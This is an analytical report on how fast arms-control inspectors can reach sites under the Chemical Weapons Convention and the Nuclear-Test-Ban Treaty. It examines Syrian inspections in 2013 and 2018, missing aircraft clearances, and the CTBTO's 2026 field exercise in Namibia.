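The timeline below counts hours from the request. It assumes that the request includes the location, that the Director-General notifies the inspected state at once with the minimum notice, and that the final flight takes four hours. In the fast case, the airport checks and the drive take a total of two hours, and the briefing takes one. Those three hours are invented, because the treaty sets no minimum for these steps.

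| Step | Fast case | Latest, declared site | Latest, undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request arrives; inspected state learns the site | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspected state acknowledges the notification | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Secretariat files the flight plan | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inspected state approves the flight plan | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Team leaves the last foreign airfield | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Team lands; Council's time to object ends | 12 | 12 | 12 |
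| Somebody starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 14 | 24 | 24 |
| Team reaches the site's perimeter | 14 | 36 | 48 |
| Team gets inside | 15 | 39 | 120 |

The fastest lawful arrival therefore takes 12 hours plus the time for checks and the drive. With the minimum notice, the slowest takes 36 hours for a declared site and 48 for an undeclared one. The table only partly applies to laboratories and test sites that a state has declared as places where it once developed chemical weapons. The team must still reach them by hour 36, but the host can take 12 hours, instead of three, to let it in.

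The whole journey could take longer than the slow columns show, because the treaty sets no deadline in hours for the team to reach the point of entry. The team must arrive in "the minimum time possible". If the Secretariat needed two days to find an aircraft, the landing would slip from hour 12 to hour 48, and everything after it would also slip by 36 hours. The Director-General could delay the notification too, and the site would then get no extra warning except through any leaks from the Council.

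In these examples, the inspected state learns the location at hour 0, so the site warning time equals the time to site, which is 14 to 48 hours. Sites had 9 hours' warning under the INF Treaty and 24 under New START.

The rules on vehicles are also weaker than those of the INF Treaty, under which missiles and launchers had to stay where they were from one hour after the time for naming the site. A state facing a challenge inspection need not begin recording departing vehicles until 12 hours after the team lands, which is 24 hours after it learned the location. It can then keep the log itself until the inspectors reach the site and take over. The inspectors may examine vehicles leaving the site, though the host can limit what they see. They may not search people who leave or their private cars, so someone could carry out a notebook or a vial.

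Even so, nobody can dismantle a production line and clean the ground under it in two days without leaving signs. Inspectors can start looking for those signs on arrival, before the host admits them, by taking air, soil, wipe and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may also use location-finding equipment to check that their escorts have brought them to the right place.

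Legal steps required by the host's own law can take up some of the remaining hours. In the United States, the government asks the site's owner for consent, and if the owner refuses, the Justice Department seeks a criminal warrant. For an undeclared site, the government would have at most 120 hours from the notification to obtain one. The State Department also chooses when to tell the site's operators about the inspection, so it can give a company that is cheating without the government's knowledge much less warning than the treaty gives the state.

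The convention sets no fixed penalty for a host that misses a deadline, but the inspectors' final report must assess how well the host cooperated, and the Council reviews the report. Under New START, a delayed team could cancel its inspection without using up its quota. The convention has no annual quota of challenge inspections, so a late team would carry on.

### Exercises, and the disputes that took other routes

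No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and none was publicly known to have done so by early December 2026. Members with complaints used other procedures. In March 2026 France and other states asked the Council to obtain a clarification from another member, which has up to ten days to reply under that procedure. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) shows that France was still writing to the Council about the request in May. Russia, which accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, expected OPCW experts to visit in 2027, according to *Следствие везли* by Фенин (2026) in the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

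The United States passed up an obvious opportunity to request a challenge inspection in 2018, when it and its allies fired missiles at suspected chemical weapons sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up a question from Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental group, about why Washington did not ask for an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to strike them. Aircraft clearance numbers were probably not the reason, so the lack of requests is poor evidence for or against the travel rules.

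The OPCW has instead practised challenge inspections in exercises, which by 2003 ranged from simple call-outs of staff to full-scale trials. After these exercises, it still had to work out how to move a large team quickly with heavy equipment, some of it classed as dangerous goods, a problem that visas could not solve. Airlines restrict such cargo, so a team that needs all its instruments may have to charter an aircraft.

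The sixth field exercise for challenge inspections took place in Thailand from 31 October to 4 November 2011, with 25 inspectors, according to an announcement carried by the Thai news site RYT9. Earlier exercises were held in Brazil, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands. All five countries volunteered to host, and Thailand published the dates in advance. Such exercises can show whether inspectors know how to secure a perimeter and negotiate access, but not whether a government with something to hide would approve a flight plan within three hours.

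More recent training has focused on work at the site. In the year to mid-2025, 13 inspectors rehearsed complex challenge inspection scenarios in Slovakia with live chemical agents, and ten people practised setting up a mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic. Others took courses on interviewing, negotiation and the legal rules. The OPCW's 2025 update lists no exercise in which a team flew into another country at 12 hours' notice.

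### The missing clearance numbers

The same update counts how many members have supplied the standing arrangements that Part II requires. The figures are for 31 May 2025.

| Arrangement | States that had supplied it | States that had supplied part of it | Remaining states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas (issued, promised or not needed) | 144 | 29, with visas for a year or less | 20 |
| Points of entry | 142 | – | 51 |
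| Standing clearance number | 51 | 15 with yearly numbers; 28 with details of how to get one quickly | 99 |
| Radio frequencies for the team | 86 | – | 107 |

All four are obligations, and most are due within 30 days. Yet 28 years after the convention took effect, about half the members had no action on clearance numbers recorded here. The visa figures are better partly because inspectors travel on a United Nations laissez-passer, a travel document that many states accept without a visa. The OPCW suggests that states that require visas could waive them for laissez-passer holders during a challenge inspection.

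The update does not identify the states it counts. Many may be small countries with little chemical industry that have seldom or never received an inspection team. That would help explain the gaps, but they still matter because a challenge inspection can take place anywhere, and a country that has declared nothing is a plausible place for an undeclared site.

An inspection can still go ahead without a clearance number if the government is willing, since it could clear the flight in an hour. But a government that wanted to delay the inspectors could put the aircraft through its normal procedure, which would take three working days, far longer than the 12 hours' notice. This would breach the convention, but the government would already have been in breach for years without consequence, and it could blame the delay on its own bureaucracy. A state that has not chosen a point of entry could obstruct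 an inspection in a similar way, because the accuser must name one in its request and Part II provides no default airport.

Staff turnover makes the lists and visas harder to keep current. Inspectors can normally serve for no more than seven years, and each new one needs acceptances and visas across the membership. Since November 2024 the OPCW has been able to rehire former inspectors, which keeps experience in the organisation, but governments still have to do the paperwork.

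### Do routine inspections count as a test?

Some officials and analysts have worried that the right to request a challenge inspection will lose its power to deter if nobody uses it. But the OPCW has much experience of getting inspectors to sites for other inspections. By the end of 2002 it had carried out 1,327 inspections in 51 countries, counting each change of team at a weapons destruction plant as a separate inspection. In 2011 it inspected 209 industrial sites and met its aims at all of them, according to the OPCW (2012).

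A routine inspection uses much of Part II. According to the American Chemical Society, the Secretariat picks a site from a confidential schedule and alerts the chosen inspectors, who then test and pack their equipment and check their visas. The Secretariat notifies the inspected state near the end of these preparations. From the airport to the site, the team follows the same steps as in a challenge inspection, so if states regularly refused visas or held up equipment, the OPCW would have found out long ago. In 2003 it reported that problems with visas and clearance numbers had harmed only a few inspections.

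The OPCW qualified that finding by noting that every inspection so far had been routine or part of the continuous monitoring of weapons destruction. Routine inspections go to declared sites, where the state expects visitors. Ordinary chemical plants get at least 48 or 120 hours' notice, depending on the chemicals they handle, which leaves time to fix a lapsed visa or wait for the next airline flight. Teams that travel by airline do not need clearance numbers, so a missing or outdated number can go unnoticed through hundreds of successful inspections.

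Non-routine missions come closer to a real test. The OPCW has sent teams to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom to deal with the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. The OPCW (2022) said such missions had helped it solve problems in deploying at short notice. They are good evidence that the Secretariat can gather people and equipment quickly, but weaker evidence of how hosts would respond to a challenge inspection, because they were ad hoc arrangements and not inspections that an accused state had to accept within 12 hours.

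Routine practice therefore gives reason to trust the inspector lists, the visas, the equipment checks and the transfer by road, but almost none to trust the clearance numbers, the flight plan deadlines or the Council's 12-hour vote. The aircraft rules are worse than untested, since the OPCW's own count shows that half the members have not supplied what the rules require. In 2025 the OPCW said it was maintaining its readiness, but in the same document it warned that missing standing arrangements could seriously affect a prompt response, and it asked members for agreements to provide aircraft at short notice.

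A budget shortfall is now a further constraint. Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its full contribution. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told staff that operational activities would pause in December. Under Part X, a state may ask before filing a request whether the Secretariat can act on it immediately. If it cannot, the Director-General must tell the state when immediate action is likely to be possible, but the treaty does not limit the delay.

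## Chemical weapons inspectors in Syria since 2013

During Syria's civil war, inspectors with valid visas could reach Damascus and still be unable to travel to its suburbs. In August 2013 a UN team already in the city took five days to reach the site of a chemical attack in Ghouta, on its outskirts. In April 2018 an OPCW team took 14 days to reach Douma, in the same area. The UN team worked under the Secretary-General's power to investigate alleged chemical attacks, and the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission worked under terms agreed with Syria in an exchange of letters, so neither visit was a challenge inspection.

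### Ghouta, August 2013

The UN team had spent months trying to enter Syria. On 20 March 2013 the Syrian government asked the UN to investigate an alleged attack at Khan Al Asal, near Aleppo. The Secretary-General set up a mission the next day, with experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it had no existing obligation under the treaty to admit inspectors or give them visas. An advance team flew to nearby Cyprus on 7 April, ready to travel on, but left 35 days later without having entered Syria.

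Syria and the UN were still negotiating the terms of the visit. Syria had asked for an inquiry into one incident, but the UN insisted on considering every credible allegation. They agreed on terms on 14 August, 147 days after Syria's request, and the mission reached Damascus on 18 August. It had permission to stay for 14 days, according to its final report, which is attached to the UN's *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013). The base in Cyprus saved no time, because the team could not use it until Syria consented.

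Three days after the mission arrived, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta. The dates below come mainly from the final report and the mission's separate report on Ghouta, which the UN (2013) published that September.

| Date in 2013 | Days since the attack | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | 0 | Rockets hit in the early morning; the Secretary-General calls for the mission to investigate |
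| 22 August | 1 | The UN formally asks Syria for access |
| 24 August | 3 | Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief, begins talks in Damascus |
| 25 August | 4 | Syria agrees to the visits and a daily ceasefire |
| 26 August | 5 | Snipers disable the lead vehicle; the team turns back, returns and spends two hours in Moadamiyah |
| 28–29 August | 7–8 | The team spends five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma |
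| 31 August | 10 | The mission leaves Syria |

Visas and flights took none of this time. Syria had already accepted terms for the mission's work, and two days after the attack the UN (2013) asked it to apply them to Ghouta. But the two sides had negotiated those terms for other sites, and Syria did not agree to the request until 25 August. A right to go on to a second site, like the one in START I, might have shortened the wait.

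Opposition forces held the areas the mission wanted to visit, and no agreement with the government bound them, so UN officials negotiated roads, timings and ceasefire guarantees with the opposition separately. They asked a prominent local opposition leader to take "custody" of the mission and asked a local doctor to prepare rooms and find patients. The route remained uncertain until the last moments.

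The ceasefire lasted five hours a day for four days, and the team spent seven and a half of those 20 hours at the sites. According to the UN's *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, on 26 August the UN expected the team to continue its site work the next day. The next visit took place on 28 August.

The delay did little harm to the chemical evidence. Two laboratories tested blood from 34 survivors, and one found signs of sarin exposure in 85 per cent of the samples and the other in 91 per cent. Objects were more affected, and the inspectors noted that people had clearly handled or moved rocket fragments and other possible evidence before the team arrived.

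Security problems kept the mission from ever visiting Khan Al Asal, the place Syria had originally asked it to investigate. By its second trip to Syria, in late September, the mission judged that soil samples from there would have negligible value. It also could not reach Saraqueb, the site of another alleged attack. Instead, its members observed a victim's autopsy in Turkey, and samples from her organs showed signs of sarin.

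### Douma, April 2018

By 2018 inspectors had much stronger rights on paper. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and Security Council resolution 2118, adopted that year, required it to accept personnel designated by the OPCW, ensure their security and give them immediate access to any site.

The dates of the Douma deployment come mainly from two statements made at the time by the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü: his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (OPCW, 2018) and an update that the OPCW (2018) published two days later.

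| Date in 2018 | Days since the attack | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Reports of an attack reach the OPCW in the evening |
| 9 April | 2 | The OPCW forms a team of nine inspectors, some of them recalled from other missions |
| 10 April | 3 | The OPCW notifies Syria and submits names for visas; Syria asks for a team the same day |
| 12–13 April | 5–6 | The team gathers in Beirut for a UN security briefing |
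| 14 April | 7 | The team reaches Damascus, on the day of Western air strikes on Syria |
| 16 April | 9 | Syria confirms that its army cannot enter Douma; Russian Military Police agree to provide security there |
| 17 April | 10 | A crowd and then gunfire force a UN reconnaissance party to withdraw |
| 21 April | 14 | Inspectors visit the first site |
| 25 April | 18 | Inspectors visit a second site |

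The OPCW's interim report, reproduced by the UN (2018), dates both the team's arrival in Damascus and the shooting one day later than Üzümcü's statements do. The table uses his dates because he gave them within days of the events.

### Competing explanations for the delay

When the team reached Damascus, Syrian and Russian officials said they still had security issues to resolve, citing mines, explosives and sleeper cells. They offered to bring 22 witnesses to the capital in the meantime. Peter Wilson, the British ambassador, told reporters that Russia and Syria had been unable to guarantee the team's safety, according to the Lebanese news site Naharnet. When a member of parliament later asked for evidence that the two countries had delayed access, the British government pointed to the week between the team's arrival in Damascus and its first visit to Douma (Parallel Parliament, *Question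 to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*).

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, blamed the UN on 16 April, saying its security department had not approved the visit (PBS, *Russia says UN delaying fact-finding mission visit in Syria*). The fact-checking site StopFake (2018) rated his statement false because the UN had said the OPCW was authorised to inspect the site. In a written reply to Western governments, published by the OPCW, Russia also said that it and Syria had asked for a team as early as 10 April.

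The OPCW attributed the delay to the security situation, and its documents partly support this. The UN security department's representative agreed with the Syrian and Russian assessment of the dangers, and Üzümcü would not send inspectors into Douma without the department's approval. The attack on the reconnaissance party reportedly killed two people and injured a Russian soldier. But on the day Ryabkov blamed the UN, Üzümcü told the OPCW's Executive Council that Syrian and Russian officials had asked the team to wait.

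The British complaint is strongest for the two days before 16 April. Syria asked for the inspectors on 10 April but did not confirm until 16 April that evacuation agreements barred its army from Douma. By then the team was in Damascus without an escort for the last part of the route. If Syria had raised the problem when it asked for the team, it could have settled the escort with Russia while the inspectors were travelling.

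The case is weaker for the five days after that. The UN spent one day on reconnaissance. After the shooting, its security department called for advance parties, crowd control, rooftop snipers and control of each area for 24 hours before a visit. The planners also found new routes and made the teams smaller. The OPCW's documents do not identify the gunmen or show that anyone arranged the attack to keep inspectors out.

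The inspectors still found gas cylinders at two sites, and laboratories detected chlorinated chemicals in samples from both. The OPCW also considered exhuming bodies and wrote to Syria about it on 26 April. Syria replied on 4 May with a list of conditions, and the OPCW dropped the idea, citing the time that had passed. Russian Military Police controlled the area while the inspectors waited, which made suspicions of tampering harder to dispel, though it does not show that anyone tampered with the sites.

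As in 2013, inspectors could work from outside Syria in the meantime. On 16 April a second team went to a neighbouring country, where it interviewed witnesses and collected samples. The mission's terms required it to notify Syria before arriving in Syria itself, but it did not have to coordinate work in other countries with Damascus, as the OPCW (2019) later explained to the Syrian government.

### Where the days went

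The table divides the time between each attack and the first site visit. Where two steps overlapped, it counts the days only once.

| Step | Ghouta | Douma |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and notification | 1 day | 3 days |
| Visas and gathering the team | 0 | 2 days |
| Travel to Damascus | 0 | 2 days |
| Waiting for the government's consent | 3 days | 0 |
| Security arrangements after consent and arrival | 1 day | 7 days |
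| Last few kilometres | Hours, including the sniper attack | Hours |
| Total | 5 days | 14 days |

The earlier formula for time to site has no term for security. Security problems accounted for half of the time it took to reach the Douma site, and in 2013 they kept the UN mission from visiting Khan Al Asal at all.

Standing visas could have saved at most two days at Douma, and probably less, because some inspectors had to return from other work. Aircraft clearances do not appear among the causes of delay in either case. A challenge inspection's 36-hour limit for reaching an undeclared site would have expired by 16 April. But resolution 2118 already required immediate access, and a shorter deadline would not have made the road safe.

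A more useful rule would require the host to name, when it accepts a team, the armed force controlling each part of the route, and to get that force's agreement before the team lands. This might have saved the two days spent arranging the escort at Douma, but even combined with standing visas it would have left at least ten of the 14 days.

### The expert Syria would not admit

Visa problems delayed another part of the OPCW's work in Syria for much longer. Since 2014, its Declaration Assessment Team had been trying to resolve gaps in the list of chemical weapons and facilities that Syria submitted when it joined the convention. The team had held 24 rounds of consultations with Syrian officials by early 2021.

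The OPCW began trying to arrange the 25th round in April 2021 and proposed May. Syria did not reply until August, when it suggested October, and then refused a visa to one member of the team. According to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), the OPCW objected that this person had visited Syria many times over seven years and that Syria had no right to decide who was on the team. A UN record of a Security Council meeting shows that the person was the team's lead technical expert and that Syria would hold the round only if the expert was excluded.

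The OPCW refused to send the team without the expert. The two sides exchanged letters instead, though Syria's foreign minister acknowledged that correspondence could not replace the consultations. The 25th round took place from 30 October to 5 November 2023, after a gap of more than two and a half years, with all the experts the OPCW required, according to another UN meeting record. At the earlier average of more than three rounds a year, about eight rounds would have taken place during the gap. Once Syria let the team in, consultations soon returned to a similar pace, with the 27th round in May 2024, according to a report circulated by the UN (2024).

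The convention lets states object to inspectors, so Syria could argue that it was entitled to exclude an individual, as Iran has done with nuclear inspectors. But the convention separately requires states to issue visas to inspectors they have accepted, and refusing the visa let Syria bar the expert without going through the objection procedure.

Syria might also have argued that these rules did not apply because the team was coming for consultations, not an inspection. That argument is weaker against Resolution 2118, which required Syria to accept the personnel the OPCW designated and did not limit that duty to inspections. The OPCW therefore had the stronger case, but it could not issue a Syrian visa itself.

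The OPCW also had little left to threaten Syria with, because its members had suspended Syria's voting rights on 21 April 2021, before the visa refusal. Replacing the expert could have allowed the consultations to resume sooner, but it would have shown other governments that they could remove a well-informed inspector by withholding a visa. Member states had created a different OPCW team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Syria refused entry to that whole team in 2019 because it did not recognise the decision that created it, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

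### Access since the fall of Assad

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In February 2025 the OPCW's then Director-General, Fernando Arias, visited Damascus with a plan that began with an inventory of sites, munitions, chemicals and documents, according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). The new government wanted the inspectors to come, although the convention's travel rules had not changed. OPCW teams returned to Syria that year, and by September they were dealing with officials there in person while Qatar represented Syria in The Hague (OPCW, 2025).

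On 10 March 2026 the UN Security Council heard that at least two of the places inspectors visited in 2025 might be sites that Syria should have declared, and that further visits were on hold because of the conflict in the region (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). This time Syria was willing to admit inspectors, but it could not resolve the delay by granting visas or aircraft clearances.

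The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). By September inspectors were back, and the OPCW had confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The Assad government had never declared some of the weapons that Syria was destroying with inspectors present, the state news agency SANA reported (Hammoud, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, 2026).

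Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, met a Syrian minister in Damascus on 13 October and praised Syria's cooperation on 24 November, according to another SANA article, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). If the pause in operations that Dallafior announced for December extends to the OPCW's work in Syria, the organisation's budget may now limit visits more than Syria does.

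## On-site inspections under the Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the 2026 exercise in Namibia

The OPCW sent nine inspectors to Douma. An inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, could involve 40 inspectors searching up to 1,000 square kilometres with many tonnes of instruments. The treaty therefore gives the inspectorate days to complete steps that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires within hours.

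The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force. By October 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026). Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can take effect had not done so. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which is formally still a preparatory commission, can detect explosions with its worldwide network of stations but has no right to inspect anywhere. It has rehearsed inspections in three large field exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026.

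### What the inspectors would have to bring

Seismic stations can show that the ground shook, but inspectors may have to find out whether a nuclear explosion caused it. They would look for small aftershocks, radioactive gases seeping to the surface, and a cavity or disturbed rock hundreds of metres down. *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, by Summers and Bramnik of the CTBTO's staff, lists 17 permitted techniques, including photography, ground-penetrating radar, gravity measurements, surveys from aircraft, and drilling. The team in Jordan set out 50 seismic stations just to detect aftershocks.

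Some of the equipment needs its own transport. For Namibia, the CTBTO's *Ground Transportation Services on a Call-off basis* (2025) specified a flatbed lorry with a five-tonne capacity to carry either a data transmission trailer or a Geoprobe, a machine that pushes sampling tubes into the ground. It also specified four cargo trucks and up to 30 four-wheel-drive pickups.

### The rules for people, aircraft and cargo

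The travel rules are in Part II of the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Many of them, including the flight plan deadlines, resemble those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the visa rule is different. Once a state has accepted an inspector, it must issue a multiple-entry or transit visa within 48 hours of receiving an application, or as soon as the team arrives at the point of entry. The visa need only last as long as the inspection requires.

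This arrangement would spare the CTBTO from keeping thousands of two-year visas up to date. That matters because many inspectors would be national experts with other jobs, and some would never go on an inspection. But the accused state would have to issue the visas during the dispute. Inspectors who relied on getting visas at the airport might learn of a refusal only after they and their cargo had landed.

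States would have to name their points of entry within 30 days after the treaty enters into force for them. A team must be able to reach any inspection area from at least one of those points within 24 hours, twice the time allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The inspectors may use a non-scheduled aircraft when airline flights would not get them to the point of entry in time. Each state must provide a standing diplomatic clearance number for such flights, also within 30 days. But if the aircraft is military, the CTBTO must ask for authorisation to enter the state's airspace, and the protocol sets no separate deadline for the answer. An air force might offer a large transport free of charge when no civil freighter is available, but accepting it could let the inspected state delay the flight, although that state would still have a general duty to ensure the team's immediate entry.

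The CTBTO must certify that each piece of equipment has been calibrated, maintained and protected, and must attach seals so that airport officials can check the certification. The inspected state can exclude equipment that is unapproved, uncertified or outside the inspection's mandate. It can't charge customs duties on approved equipment, and its checks don't extend the deadline for the transfer.

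That deadline is 36 hours after arrival, unless the two sides agree on another time. By then the inspected state must do everything in its power to get the team, its baggage and its equipment to the inspection area. The team must start work within 72 hours of arrival, even if the transfer is postponed.

The two sides can also agree on a basing point, which is an intermediate stop nearer the inspection area, and on a flight plan for getting there. This could help if the point of entry had a runway long enough for a heavy freighter but the remote inspection area had only a small airstrip.

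### Nine days from request to work

Under Article IV of the treaty, a state that wants an inspection sends its request to the CTBTO's Executive Council and Director-General at the same time. The Director-General must pass the request to the accused state within six hours and ask for an explanation. The accused state then has 72 hours to provide one.

The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's own Council vote to stop it.

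The team must reach the point of entry within six days after the Council receives the request, and the accused state must have at least 24 hours' notice of the landing. The table lists each step at its latest permitted time, in hours from the request.

| Step | Latest hour |
|---|---|
| Director-General passes the request to the accused state | 6 |
| Accused state gives its explanation | 78 |
| Council decides | 96 |
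| Director-General notifies the state of the inspection | 120 |
| Team reaches the point of entry | 144 |
| Team and equipment reach the inspection area | 180 |
| Team starts work | 216 |

Inspectors can thus take up to 180 hours, or seven and a half days, to reach the site, and they start work by the end of the ninth day. A chemical weapons team that landed after the minimum notice period would reach an undeclared site within 48 hours. The request includes a map of the proposed inspection area, so the accused state has 174 to 180 hours' warning of the location if every later step takes the maximum time.

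A state can use that time to remove vehicles, cables and paperwork, but not an underground cavity. Some of the other evidence disappears by itself. Xenon-133, one of the radioactive gases the inspectors would look for, has a half-life of about 5.2 days, so 77 per cent of it remains after two days and 30 per cent after nine. Argon-37, another of these gases, has a half-life of about 35 days, so 84 per cent remains after nine days. Aftershocks also become rarer. Gas from a deep explosion may take days or weeks to seep out, however, so a team that arrived on the second day might find none. These changes begin at the explosion, but the treaty's time limits start only when a state has gathered its evidence and requested an inspection.

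### When the cargo sets the pace

The CTBTO's staff would start preparing as soon as they had a complete request, without waiting for the Council's vote. If the aircraft leaves only after approval, the earliest landing time is:

**L = max(D + N, max(D, A) + F)**

Here L is the hour of landing, D is the hour when the Council approves the inspection and the Director-General notifies the state, and N is the 24-hour notice period. A is the hour when the people and equipment are ready to leave, and F is the flight time. The formula differs from the earlier one for time to site because preparation now runs alongside the decision.

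Suppose finding a freighter, packing and loading take 72 hours and the flight takes 10. These figures are invented, though 10 hours is about right for the 8,000 kilometres from Vienna to Walvis Bay in Namibia. If the Council takes its full 96 hours, the cargo is ready a day before the vote and the team lands at hour 120, as soon as the notice period ends. Faster packing would make no difference. If the Council approves the inspection after 24 hours, the state's notice period ends at hour 48 but the cargo doesn't land until hour 82, so the equipment delays the inspectors by 34 hours.

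In this example, the cargo determines the landing time whenever the Council decides before hour 58. If the Council decided later, the warehouse's delay would not show in the landing time. To meet the six-day limit with a ten-hour flight, all the cargo must be in the air by hour 134.

The inspectors need not bring everything on the first flight. The protocol at first restricts them to methods such as visual searches, radiation measurements, sampling and listening for aftershocks. They may use ground-penetrating radar, gravity measurements and most of the other methods only if the inspection continues after a progress report, which is due within 25 days of the Council's approval. Drilling needs separate approval. The CTBTO could therefore fly the first set of instruments and send some of the rest by sea, since a cargo ship takes roughly two to three weeks from northern Europe to Namibia. The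 Council might never allow it to use the equipment sent by sea, but shipping that equipment would cost far less than another cargo plane.

### Kazakhstan and Jordan

The 2008 exercise took place at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Summers and Bramnik list 17 techniques, of which the team fully practised four, partly practised five and did not practise eight, though it saw a demonstration of argon-37 measurement. The team had 30 seismic stations. Member states had contributed its radiation monitoring equipment, which did not meet the CTBTO's specifications.

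The 2014 team practised 15 of the 17 techniques at least in part near the Dead Sea in Jordan. It left out only drilling and resonance seismometry, a way of looking for cavities. But six of the 15, including measuring both radioactive gases, relied or may have relied on support from member states.

The protocol allows the CTBTO to borrow equipment, which saves it from buying and storing costly instruments it may never use. For a real inspection, however, borrowing could mean collecting equipment from several countries within six days. Every lender would need to have its instrument in working order, obtain any export papers and get it to the aircraft. The slowest lender would determine A in the formula, unless the team left without that instrument. Lenders are responsible for maintaining and calibrating their equipment, but the CTBTO must still certify it before an inspection.

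By 2025 the CTBTO had made 14 of the techniques fully available for the next exercise, though it planned to hire some of the equipment for two of them. It could analyse argon-37 away from the site but was still developing a way to measure it in the field. Drilling remained a concept, so none of the three exercises could show whether the CTBTO can get a drilling rig to a remote area.

### A new host for the 2026 exercise

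The CTBTO originally planned to hold the third exercise in Sri Lanka. New Era's *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO executive secretary* still listed Sri Lanka as the location when Robert Floyd won a second term. Sri Lanka later withdrew, and Namibia offered to take its place.

The replacement exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in the Erongo Region, on Namibia's Atlantic coast. The starting date is the CTBTO's; Namib Times gave 5 October. According to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), about 250 people took part, including stand-in inspectors nominated by member states, CTBTO staff and outside evaluators. A real team would normally have no more than 40 inspectors and assistants. The rest of the 250 were there to run, support, observe or assess the exercise.

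The CTBTO moved about 150 tonnes of technical and support equipment to Namibia by sea and air. A large civil freighter such as a Boeing 747 carries a little over 100 tonnes, so the load would have needed two by weight alone. A real inspection might need less equipment, because the team would be smaller and would not have to stage an exercise. But the equipment sent by ship could not have arrived within the treaty's six days.

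The team was to enter through Walvis Bay and work from a base in Swakopmund, just up the coast. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, reported that by 16 October inspectors were searching about 900 square kilometres for sites the organisers had planted. If the team's 72 hours began on 10 October, they ran out on 13 October, so a report published on the 16th does not show whether the search began on time.

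### What Namibia tested and what was ready beforehand

The preparations had started by 18 September 2025, 387 days before the exercise began, when the CTBTO invited bids to supply aircraft (*Provision of Aircraft Services for Preparatory Activities*, 2025). Four days later it invited bids for the cars, trucks and drivers. It then expected the exercise to start on 28 September 2026, but later postponed it by almost two weeks.

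The point of entry had also been settled long before. The CTBTO's *Hotel Services for Integrated Field Exercise (IFE26) in Walvis Bay* (2025) asked hotels in early November 2025 for rooms for up to 100 people on the busiest night, 10 October 2026. It also asked for conference rooms for that day and the next, and up to 20 minivan trips to or from the airport.

In April the CTBTO issued a further invitation, *Field support services and site preparation for IFE 26 in Namibia* (2026). It had also planned trials of survey flights and communications for February, training for Namibian personnel in June, and visits to the country in March and from late June to early July.

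Visas were an easy part of the preparations. The Namibian Embassy in Germany's *Entry at Port of Walvis Bay* lists the town's airport among the places where travellers could get visas on arrival from 1 April 2025. Namibia introduced that system for visitors in general, about 18 months before the exercise. Issuing visas at Walvis Bay is therefore practical, but a government accused of a secret nuclear test might still refuse them to 40 inspectors.

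Namibia's Cabinet had authorised the exercise, according to NAMPA's *Namibia to host CTBTO field exercise monitoring event in 2026* (2025), and a committee from several ministries prepared for it. The protocol's customs exemption was not yet in force, so Namibia admitted the cargo voluntarily. If the exemption were in force, an inspected state would have to apply it to the equipment even if it did not want the inspection.

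The table compares the journey under the treaty with the arrangements for Namibia.

| Part of the journey | Under the treaty | For the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning which country to visit | From the request, six days or less before landing | More than a year ahead |
| Visas | Within 48 hours, or on arrival | General visa-on-arrival system already running |
| Moving the equipment | In time for work to start by hour 216 | By sea and air |
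| Vehicles and lodging | Inspected state provides or arranges them and recovers the cost | CTBTO invited bids 11 to 13 months ahead |
| Formalities at the point of entry | Must not delay the 36-hour transfer | Planned for Walvis Bay |
| Transfer to the inspection area | Up to 36 hours | A short drive by way of Swakopmund |
| Setting up and starting work | Within 72 hours of landing | Practised in the field |

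The exercise could properly test only the last stages of the journey, in which the team presents its papers, has its equipment checked, sets up a base and sends out the first search parties. These stages are worth practising because a team that needs four days to unpack would miss the 72-hour limit even with a cooperative host. The planners could also introduce events to speed up or disrupt the team's work, so they could imitate an obstructive official at the airport.

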